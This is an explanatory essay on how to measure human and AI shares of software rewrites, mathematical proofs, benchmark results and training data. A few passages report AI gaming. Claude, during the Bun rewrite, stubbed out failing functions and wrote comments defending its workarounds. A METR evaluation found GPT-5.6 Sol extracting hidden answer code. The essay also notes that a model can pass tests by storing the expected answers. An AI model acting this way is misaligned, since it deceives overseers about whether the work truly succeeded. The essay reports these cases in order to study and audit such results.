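Another measure is the acceptance rate, the fraction of an AI's suggestions that programmers keep. If a programmer accepts 300 of a tool's 1,000 suggestions, the rate is 30%, whether those 300 make up nearly all of the program or a small part of it.

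Microsoft began testing GitHub's Copilot coding agent in May 2025 on dotnet/runtime, a repository of millions of lines of code at the core of its .NET software platform. According to a summary by daily.dev, the agent submitted 878 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in ten months. The team merged 535 of them and reported a success rate of 67.9%. Those 535 are 61% of the total, so the reported rate presumably excludes about 90 requests that were still undecided.

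The acceptance rate depended on the task, from 84.7% for cleaning up and removing code to 54.5% for making it faster. It also rose from 41.7% to about 71% once the agent had proper setup instructions. If people put effort into those instructions, a higher acceptance rate can result from more human help. Tests made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added, so counting lines would mostly credit it with code that checks the product rather than code that customers run.

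The third measure, labour, is the human time share from the support desk example. It is the hours people spent divided by the hours they would have needed without AI. Two large rewrites from 2026 show how much these measures can differ.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. He and his team work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making Claude look good, though his account includes many of Claude's mistakes.

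Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in one language should map onto the other. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which Sumner reviewed, and he tried the procedure on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read their output and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong.

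His corrections were brief but affected a lot of code. Two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude began to interfere with each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, Claude started replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem was gone within a few hours.

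People wrote almost none of the new lines, because Sumner chose to fix the procedure rather than the code. He estimated that the work would have taken a small team a year. If that means three engineers working 220 days each, his 11 days were 1.7% of that labour, or 3.3% if he worked double shifts. The Bun team merged the result as one very large pull request, so the acceptance rate was 1 out of 1.

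The information share would probably be much higher, because a translation is easy to predict from the original, as with the story that a user had ChatGPT rewrite in the second person. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in Zig over a year, before language models could help. Xie and colleagues haven't tested φ on code, and AI may have written some of the later Zig, but much of what the Rust version does clearly comes from human work that a count of its lines would miss. The existing test suite, with a million checks, was also essential, because Claude used the failed tests to find its mistakes.

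The agents also wrote the lines early. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they translated all the code in about two days, but none of it worked yet. They then had to fix thousands of compiler errors and get the tests to pass on six kinds of computer, which took most of the 11 days and much of Sumner's attention.

### Rewriting GitHub's Copilot software in 14 weeks

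GitHub did its rewrite more gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company replaced the software that runs its Copilot agent with more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. It did this in 128 pull requests, with human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

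*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) adds that the engineer had a team's support and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. If a team of five had done the job, the engineer's 14.5 weeks would be 5.6% of the labor for a one-year project and 2.8% for a two-year one. If the colleagues who reviewed and tested the code worked as many hours in total as the lead engineer, both percentages double.

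People account for a larger share of the cost. If an engineer costs the company $300,000 a year, 14.5 weeks of the engineer's time costs about $84,000. Adding the $120,000 AI bill brings the total to $204,000, so the human share is 41%.

A staffing bound can show how closely anyone could have read the code. To read 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks of 40 hours, one engineer would have had to read 23 lines a minute and do nothing else. Ten reviewers would each have had to read about two lines a minute, which is demanding but possible. Bun's pull request added more than a million lines, so Sumner would have had to read one line a second for 11 days without sleeping. He didn't attempt this, and relied mainly on the tests and on copies of Claude to find faults.

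OpenAI describes a project that, unlike the two rewrites, did not start from an existing program. Three engineers started with an empty repository and a few templates, directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for five months, and ended up with about a million lines. The share of human-written lines was about as low as at Bun, but the human information share was probably much lower, because Codex had no human-written program to translate. The human labour was greater, at up to 15 engineer-months.

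### Levels and cards for proofs

Counting lines or pages is even less helpful in mathematics, where one short argument can matter more than the other 50 pages of a paper. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) suggest describing the human role instead of calculating it. They built Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that proposes a proof, checks it and revises it until the proof passes its checker or the agent runs out of attempts. They rate each result on two axes.

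The first axis, autonomy, has three levels:

- **H, primarily human:** people produced the core mathematics, and any AI contribution was minor or something the authors could have supplied themselves.
- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both contributed something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The second axis rates the result's importance as 0 (negligible novelty, like a competition problem), 1 (minor novelty), 2 (publishable), 3 (a major advance) or 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Level 2 is deliberately broad and covers most papers that professional mathematicians write. People often assume that an open problem was hard when they hear that AI solved it by itself, and this axis is meant to prevent that confusion. Several of Aletheia's solutions to open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, for instance,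 rank as A0, meaning autonomous but of negligible novelty.

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale with only one axis, running from no AI to an agent that carries out a research plan for hours or days while a person steers and audits it. The scale suits its purpose of helping researchers choose a way of working, but a reader couldn't use it to tell whether 20 hours of unattended work had produced a breakthrough or an exercise.

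Because a level summarises the human role in one letter, Feng and colleagues also propose a human-AI interaction card, which lists what each party did, in order, with a link to the original prompts and outputs. One of their cards covers a paper they rate A2, on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. The table below expands on that card. The three rows on groups (mathematical objects that describe symmetries) correspond to the published card, and the first and last rows come from the paper's account of the project.

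| Stage | People | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Calculated some eigenweights but could not find a general formula | Nothing |
| Groups of type A | Posed the problem | Solved it, using techniques from a field the mathematicians did not know well |
| Groups of type C | Posed the problem | Solved it by adapting the same techniques |
| Groups of type D | Posed the problem | Solved it by adapting the same techniques |
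| Writing the paper | Wrote the final text and took responsibility for it | Supplied all the mathematical content |

The researchers gave the same three prompts to Gemini Deep Think, which is built on the same underlying model, and it failed on all of them. This is some evidence that the prompts did not give the solution away.

The card leaves out failed attempts. The eigenweights paper came out of a larger test of research-level problems, and AI made no progress by itself on most of them. Somebody had to collect those problems and recognise a good answer. A company that published cards only for its successes could describe each one accurately and still make its system look far more independent than it is.

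Level H can also conflict with the removal test. Suppose a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea, and the research would never have happened without that conversation, but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own. Feng and colleagues would rate the result H because the mathematics came from a person. The removal test would give the AI all the credit, since there would have been no result without it.

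AI companies benefit when people overestimate their systems, and Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians can also gain publicity by overstating how much AI contributed to their work. Because both may have a reason to exaggerate, it is a good idea to publish the prompts along with the level.

### The objection to percentages

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, argue against dividing a proof into human and machine percentages. They examined recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the field that φ comes from. They write that a percentage has no stable interpretation unless its author specifies what it measures. Time, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can all give different answers, and some of these measures are highly subjective.

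Different measures can give very different shares for the same work. In an invented example, a mathematician spends 240 hours on a 20-page proof but can't get past one obstacle. An AI works on it for two hours and finds a half-page lemma, a smaller result that resolves the problem. The AI's share is 0.8% of the hours and 2.5% of the pages. The removal test gives both the AI and the mathematician a share of 100%, because there would be no theorem without either one's work.

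Contributions can also depend on each other. A person may reduce a problem to a simpler one, which allows an AI to prove a lemma that the person then uses to finish the proof. The Shapley value would divide the credit between the person and the AI, but only by convention.

The objection is strongest against claims like "AI did 80% of this proof", which don't define what the 80% measures. It is weaker against φ or a share of labour, because both have a defined meaning. Tian and Narayanan also say they want to describe how research happens, not to allocate credit. An employer deciding how many engineers to assign to the next rewrite still needs a number, and the share of hours is a reasonable one.

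One recommendation is for authors to describe the AI's role at each of four stages: formulating the problem, finding the solution, checking it and explaining it. This can reveal differences that a single figure would hide. In one project on the capacity of an unreliable communication channel, AI agents developed the arguments, reviewed them and drafted the paper. The author posed the question and steered the work, but said that he did not fully understand the proof. In two papers on a different channel, Vincent Tan also had substantial help from AI, but reported checking every statement and proof himself. Readers therefore have much better grounds for trusting Tan's results, whatever percentage came from AI.

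Authors who describe the AI's role instead of giving a percentage may leave out the important parts. For many of the papers they examined, Tian and Narayanan couldn't tell whether the AI had answered a single prompt or taken part in a long exchange. An author who writes only that AI "assisted with the proofs" avoids a misleading percentage but tells readers little about what the AI did.

### Who had the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof

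On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published the proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Its agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof, so the remaining dispute is about credit.

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

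Buckmaster's concern is reasonable. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a great deal of AI help, that the equations can blow up even without an outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The proof makes it more believable that the two already had a serious approach in September, but it doesn't show what OpenAI had heard about it.

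OpenAI's account is also plausible. Mathematicians have often found the same idea independently, and a company running about 10,000 agents can explore many approaches at once. Even if someone there had heard about the method, producing a complete proof that a computer can check would still have taken much more work.

The two accounts may be compatible, because people can hear about work without seeing it. A rumour that an approach is promising can be valuable by itself. If 16 approaches look equally good, learning which one works provides only 4 bits of information, but it could save the effort of trying the other 15. Such a hint would barely increase the human share of the information, even though it might be the most important human contribution to the proof.

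If OpenAI released the complete logs of its agents' 88 hours of work, they would show which agent first wrote down the method and what instructions it had. If the instructions named the method, we would know that a person had suggested it, but not where that person got it. If the instructions didn't name it, the agents might have found it themselves, or the model might have picked it up during training. The logs begin after training ends, so they can't distinguish these two possibilities.

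Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs after it solved some Erdős problems that already had published solutions, to make sure it hadn't looked them up. They concluded that it had found the solutions independently, but conceded that it could have absorbed them indirectly in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Settling the Navier–Stokes question would require dated drafts from Buckmaster and Alpöge, OpenAI's internal messages about the project, and records of what its model was trained on and when. The system boundary also matters here, because an estimate that counts only OpenAI's staff and agents would give the same human share whether or not the idea came from outside the company.

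### A proof signed by Claude

In the other famous case of 2026, the machine is the credited author. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. If you rotate a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a standard kind of space with infinitely many dimensions, must have a closed, nontrivial invariant subspace. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

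According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A card for this result would credit the model with the argument, and people with some of the checking and with the problem, which they had posed long before.

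Aletheia's developers made the opposite choice about authorship. People wrote and signed all the Aletheia papers, including the one whose mathematics came entirely from AI. Feng and colleagues argue that authors are accountable for everything in a paper, and that only people can bear this responsibility. A proof checker can confirm that Claude's operator has the required property, but not that the paper properly credits earlier mathematicians. If the credit is wrong, somebody at Anthropic will have to correct it.

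A signature is also much less informative than a card. Readers can't learn from it how many attempts the model made, whether anyone suggested an approach, or how the researchers chose this problem. The same byline could appear on a level A result on Aletheia's scale, where Claude worked from a plain statement of the problem, and on a level C result, where a researcher supplied an essential idea.

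## Finding the human help inside a test result

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on the people who set up and graded the test as well as on the AI, though companies usually quote it as a fact about their AI. A public demonstration is even harder to interpret because it has only one or two tasks and usually no published rules.

### Seven inputs to look for

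An auditor can go through a test in order and ask who did each step. The testers can log human help so that readers can judge its effect, freeze it before the test so that nobody can adapt it to the results, or remove it and rerun the test.

| Human input | How it can change the score | How to log it | How to freeze or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and rewording tasks | People drop tasks the system fails or make a task clearer | Publish the original wording, the edits and the discarded tasks | Fix the list before any run and paste tasks in verbatim |
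| Preparing the environment | People install the right software or supply the right files | Publish the setup script | Give every system an identical fresh machine |
| Writing the scaffold | Its prompts and checks may suit these particular tasks | Publish the code and the tasks people used to tune it | Tune on separate tasks, then also run the model with one plain prompt |
| Giving hints | A hint may contain the key idea | Publish the whole transcript | Block all messages after the start |
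| Restarting failed runs | The system gets extra attempts | Record every run and the reason for each restart | Allow restarts only for technical faults, under the same rule for everyone |
| Selecting the best output | A person discards the wrong answers | Publish every output | Score the first output or a random one |
| Grading | Graders may be lenient or know whose answer they are reading | Publish the grades and the reasons | Hide the system's identity, or use an automatic checker |

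The auditor shouldn't assume that people did every step. For *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research problems, AI agents helped find candidate problems, check that they were still open and write formal versions of them.

People who grade a system's answers do part of its work if their grades decide which answers get published. Suppose a system produces 100 answers and the graders approve 10. If the company publishes only those 10, the graders have contributed to the result by removing the 90 bad answers. If it publishes all 100 with their grades, the graders have only measured the system.

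Small edits to a task can matter a lot. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could find the mistake in an invalid answer by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. The answer contained two proofs, and the second relied on the first. The researchers cut the second proof by hand and added an assumption that specialists take for granted, so that neither the extra proof nor the missing assumption would distract the agent from the real mistake. They disclosed both changes, but someone who saw only the agent's verdict wouldn't know that people had narrowed the search.

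Rewording problems for an AI system used to take people much more work. In 2024, people translated the International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started on them. Aletheia reads and writes ordinary mathematical prose, so nobody has to translate problems for it.

### Picking the best of several answers

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A person who recognises and picks a correct answer whenever one appears therefore raises the success rate from 20% to about 67%, without writing any of the answer. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

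If the person instead picked one of the five at random, the rate would still be 20%. By the removal test, the person's judgement accounts for 70% of the result, since (67 − 20) ÷ 67 = 0.70.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often far from true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

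If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds in half of its attempts at the rest, its overall success rate is 50%. The formula predicts that choosing the best of five attempts would raise this to 97%. The true figure would be 66%, because choosing among attempts can't help with tasks the agent always fails. An auditor who has all the runs should count the tasks with at least one correct answer instead of relying on the formula.

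### When a checker can replace the person

If a program can recognise a correct answer, the system can make five attempts and choose one by itself. The 67% is then the system's own success rate, although the report should state that the system took up to five attempts.

A proof checker can test an AI system's work without human help. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a team of AI agents that proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs. One agent wrote a proof, and if the checker returned an error message, another agent revised the proof until it passed or the attempts ran out. The run took about 16 days, and a person only had to start it. But people had built the system and decided which statements were worth proving.

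A checker can only apply the rule people give it, so a person still has to decide whether the rule captures what they want. *OpenFrontiers* rejected one version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous problem in logic, because that version follows trivially from another well-known hypothesis. A proof checker could confirm every step of that argument without detecting that it misses the point of the problem. It also can't determine whether someone has already published the same proof.

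Software tests are easier to fool than proof checkers because they try only some inputs. If a program is supposed to sort any list but the tests contain only ten, a model could pass by storing the ten expected answers. To catch this, someone has to read the code or write more tests that the model hasn't seen.

Another language model can check answers written in ordinary prose, but it may approve wrong ones. Google DeepMind's trial on the Erdős problems shows how much work this can leave for people.

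### Seven hundred Erdős problems

From December 2 to 9, 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 problems still listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's questions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the count at every stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | – | 100% |
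| Candidate answers that Aletheia's own checker passed, and that people then had to sort | 212 | 30% | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark definitely right or wrong | 200 | 94% | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 32% | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 21% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions, including two partial ones | 4 | 31% | 0.6% |

A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problems' fields, first cut the 212 answers to 27. A smaller group of specialists then examined those closely. The 27 doesn't fit into the table, because the first group must have already set aside at least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers.

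Fifty of the 63 answers were correct but pointless. In most of these, Aletheia had misread the question, often because its prompts did not include the database's conventions for terms with several meanings. Adding those conventions would have been reasonable, but it would have been human help with the wording, and the two scores would not have been comparable.

Nine of the remaining 13 answers were to problems already solved in the literature. In five cases Aletheia had found the published solution, and in four it had apparently rediscovered one. Searching the literature took people longer than checking the proofs, and as they searched, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four. The team's experts judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

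The team also replaced Aletheia's original answer to only one problem, 1051, with the answer from another run. Five mathematicians had graded the original and couldn't agree, because one of them thought a step was too vague to count as proved. The team published both versions, as the inventory would require.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as Aletheia's success rate at proving things. The 13 includes solutions it located rather than proved, and some of the 700 problems weren't really open. The rate could also be too low, because the team didn't have enough experts to read answers to all 700 problems and nobody knows how many good answers Aletheia's checker rejected.

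How much people contributed depends on what counts as the job. Aletheia found the mathematical arguments and needed people only to correct minor inaccuracies and polish the writing. But people were essential to producing a reliable list of solved problems. Without them, the list would have had 212 entries, of which only about one in 16 answered the intended question.

### FirstProof, run by the developers

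FirstProof began in February 2026 as a set of ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published. Anyone could try them for about a week, and the organisers didn't verify how much help an AI had received. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that they pasted the problems verbatim into the AI agent Aletheia and sent it no further messages while it produced its answers. Aletheia solved six of the ten, according to most of the experts they consulted.

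People still wrote a second prompt, which had a model check each answer and format it as a paper. This step rejected one answer and had the model revise two others. People also chose between the answers of two versions of Aletheia, A and B, and found experts to grade them. Some of these experts had ties to Google.

Version A alone solved four problems and version B solved five. Choosing the better answer to each problem gave six, whereas choosing at random would have given 4.5 on average. The choice therefore added 1.5 problems, a quarter of the result. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose, and that selection by experts can be a huge advantage. On Problem 8, only five of the seven experts accepted the chosen answer, mainly because they disagreed about how much detail a proof needs.

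### FirstProof, run by the organisers

For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They gave each system a fresh cloud computer, the same ten problems and up to 24 hours, allowed no interaction, and published the logs. Two or three mathematicians graded each answer without knowing which system had written it.

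This removed hints and selection by the developers, but people still chose the problems, and how they chose them affects what a score means. They first tried the candidate problems on several leading models and discarded two because an AI had found a result in the literature that quickly gave the answer. None of the models solved any of the ten that remained. A system that passes five of them has therefore passed half of a set that was hard for similar models, and it might solve a much larger fraction of ordinary research problems.

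Restarts also affected the results. One system, ProofCouncil, returned nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept producing errors until its time limit expired. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same problem with an answer from a separate retry. The organisers disclosed both facts, but a reader who compares only the totals would attribute the difference on that problem to mathematical ability.

### The same model with different scaffolds

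Three of the systems relied on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, so their results show what a scaffold can add. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt, written by an OpenAI researcher. The other two, ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness, called the model repeatedly using more elaborate code written by academic teams. In the table, an answer passes if the organisers judged it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

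| System | Passed | Passed, without Problem 6 | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 5 of 10 | 4 of 9 | $117 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | 4 of 9 | $4,799 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |

The UCLA system passed the same five problems as the single prompt, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two more than the single prompt on the nine problems that both answered. One of the two extra problems was about random processes, and ProofCouncil solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. By the removal test, ProofCouncil's scaffold accounts for a third of its result.

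That estimate is uncertain because each system had only one run, and a difference of two problems could be luck. ProofCouncil also partly relied on other models, so its advantage may not come from the scaffold alone. The UCLA comparison is cleaner and shows that a complicated scaffold doesn't necessarily raise the score.

Aletheia's scaffold has had a clearer effect. Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think on 30 olympiad-level problems, using the same base model for both. Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think scored with any amount of computing they tested. They found that asking the model to check a finished answer separately helped it notice flaws it had missed while writing.

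The same comparison included PhD-level exercises. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of them, and more than 82% of its answers were right. If it had answered 59 out of 100 and got 83% of those right, it would have solved about 49. Both percentages are useful, since users save time when a system reports failure instead of giving a wrong answer, but a headline with only the 82% figure would be misleading.

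A scaffold contains human work, but people write it once and can reuse it on any number of problems. Reports should therefore separate its contribution from help that someone gives during each run. Giving all models the same scaffold makes it possible to compare them more fairly. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which uses a standard test program across nine benchmarks and checks the agents' logs for shortcuts.

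### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, using the time a human expert would need:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, this is two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
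3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance.

For example, an agent might succeed on 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, even if it finishes a typical two-hour task in 10 minutes.

When METR (2026) described the suite in March, it contained about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Before a test, METR's staff choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small, separate set of tasks. They restart runs when equipment breaks, and sometimes repair the tasks. Afterwards, several people review runs in which the AI system may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

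That review can greatly change the result. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The model's outputs were the same in all three cases, so the 24-fold difference comes from how people chose to score them.

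The scale is also harder to use for the strongest models, because the test suite has few tasks left that they can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

Equal increases in the horizon don't always represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

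METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did less well where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. No automatic checker could have made that assessment, so testing such abilities currently requires more human grading.

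A long time horizon does not directly measure how much help an agent receives in deployment. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while a real user may have to explain the project, answer questions and check the result. A median turn of 45 seconds in Claude Code is therefore compatible with a horizon of many hours.

Suppose a company gives an agent with a two-hour horizon ten tasks that would each take a person two hours, and it fails five. If automatic tests identify the failures and a person redoes those tasks, the person works 600 minutes instead of 1,200, so the human time share is 50%. If the person also spends 30 minutes checking each of the ten results, the share rises to 75%. If instead a five-minute answer to a question would prevent each failure, the person works 25 minutes, and the share is about 2%.

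## Estimating dependence on human training data and feedback

Intervention counts and test scores don't measure how much a trained model's abilities depend on the text, labels and ratings that people produced earlier. The removal test, which retrains the model without any human writing and measures how much worse it gets, is also a poor way to estimate this dependence. A language model can do almost nothing without that writing, so the result is always close to 100%, and removing any other essential input, such as the computer chips, would give a similar result.

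Such a result can't distinguish one language model from another. It is more useful to ask what a model loses when its developer removes one kind of data or one group's work, and what could replace the removed data.

### What happens when the data is halved

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the quantity of its training data. It usually measures performance by loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The best-known version is the Chinchilla law, which takes its name from a 2022 model:

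L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models on web text and estimated E = 1.8383, A = 216.58, α = 0.2999, B = 4,964.42 and β = 0.4274. For a model with 250 million parameters, the first two terms add up to 2.49. The data term adds 0.33 if the model trains on 6 billion tokens and 0.44 if it trains on 3 billion.

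| Training text | Loss | As uncertain as choosing evenly among |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 2.82 | 17 tokens |
| 3 billion tokens | 2.94 | 19 tokens |
| None | 10.37 | 32,000 tokens |

The last row assumes that an untrained model guesses evenly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. This row doesn't use the formula, which gives an infinite loss at zero tokens.

Halving the data raises the loss by only 4%. Training on all 6 billion tokens lowers the loss by 7.55 compared with guessing, and removing a random half raises it by 0.11, or 1.5% of that improvement. The removal test therefore assigns each half 1.5% of the improvement, although removing both would eliminate all of it. The Shapley value assigns each half 50%, because they are interchangeable. The company could truthfully say that it would hardly miss either half, even though it would have no model without the writers' text.

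The effect can be even smaller for larger models. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the original law and found that its developers had rounded the figures too much and stopped the fitting procedure too early. With the corrected figures, halving Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens raises its loss by 1.1%, from 1.974 to 1.996, compared with 1.6% under the original figures.

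Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small rise can hide a serious gap in one subject. If only three documents describe a rare disease, a random half of the data has a one in eight chance of containing none of them. A model trained on that half might be unable to answer questions about the disease, but its average loss would barely change.

### Removing one group's work

An ablation tests a system by removing one part of it, such as some of its training data. The developer trains one model on all the data and another without the chosen material, keeps the rest of the procedure the same, and compares the two models' scores. Each comparison requires another training run, so researchers mostly use small models.

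Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how a model's performance changes when its training data excludes websites that opt out of AI training. They took a collection of educational web pages and removed every site that, as of January 2025, told AI companies' crawlers not to copy it, which removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with all the sites, 42.8 without those that had opted out, and 42.6 when they also removed 1,158 news publishers.

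Journalism may still be useful to a language model despite this result. Other sites had republished some of the articles, so removing the opted-out sites only reduced the share of documents containing a long passage from the New York Times from 0.354% to 0.267%. Each model also trained on the same number of tokens, so other text took the place of the missing articles. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing the news, which is smaller than the effect of losing it without replacement.

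Medical text was harder to replace. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the opted-out sites, and trained it on another 100 billion. With more of the same text, it scored 61.4 on questions about biomedical research. When the extra text included opted-out medical sites, it scored 63.0, and its score on a second test of health and science was 46.9 instead of 44.5. The evidence on news is weaker. On 1,000 questions based on New York Times articles, removing the opted-out sites lowered a model's score from 28.9% to 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions that could easily be chance.

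Some developers already accept these losses. *Apertus* (2025) describes an openly available language model whose developers applied websites' latest opt-outs even to pages collected earlier. Professionally written books may be harder to give up. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted text less well when their additional training left out Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books.

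An ablation should also include a control that removes the same amount of unrelated text, since otherwise the model might get worse just because it had less training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) used such a control and found that the model's recall of facts hardly changed as long as the text that stated them stayed in. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents about a fact made models less likely to learn it, but they sometimes learned it anyway.

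### Estimating influence without retraining

Ablation is impractical for measuring the contribution of each document. If a model trained on a billion documents, testing them one by one would take a billion more training runs. Influence functions avoid this by estimating how a model's answer would change if one training example counted very slightly more or less, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains. The calculation takes four steps:

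1. For the chosen answer, find the gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to make the answer more likely.
2. Find the gradient for a training example in the same way.
3. Adjust for curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient itself changes as the parameters change.
4. Multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results.

In a model with only two parameters, the answer's adjusted gradient might be (2, 1). A training example with gradient (3, −1) would score 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so training on it made the answer more likely. An example with gradient (−1, −2) would score −4, so training on it made the answer less likely.

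The third step takes the most computation. The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

Researchers still need to retrain some models to check whether the approximations work. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each trained further on a different half of a dataset. Good influence scores should predict which versions do best on a given passage.

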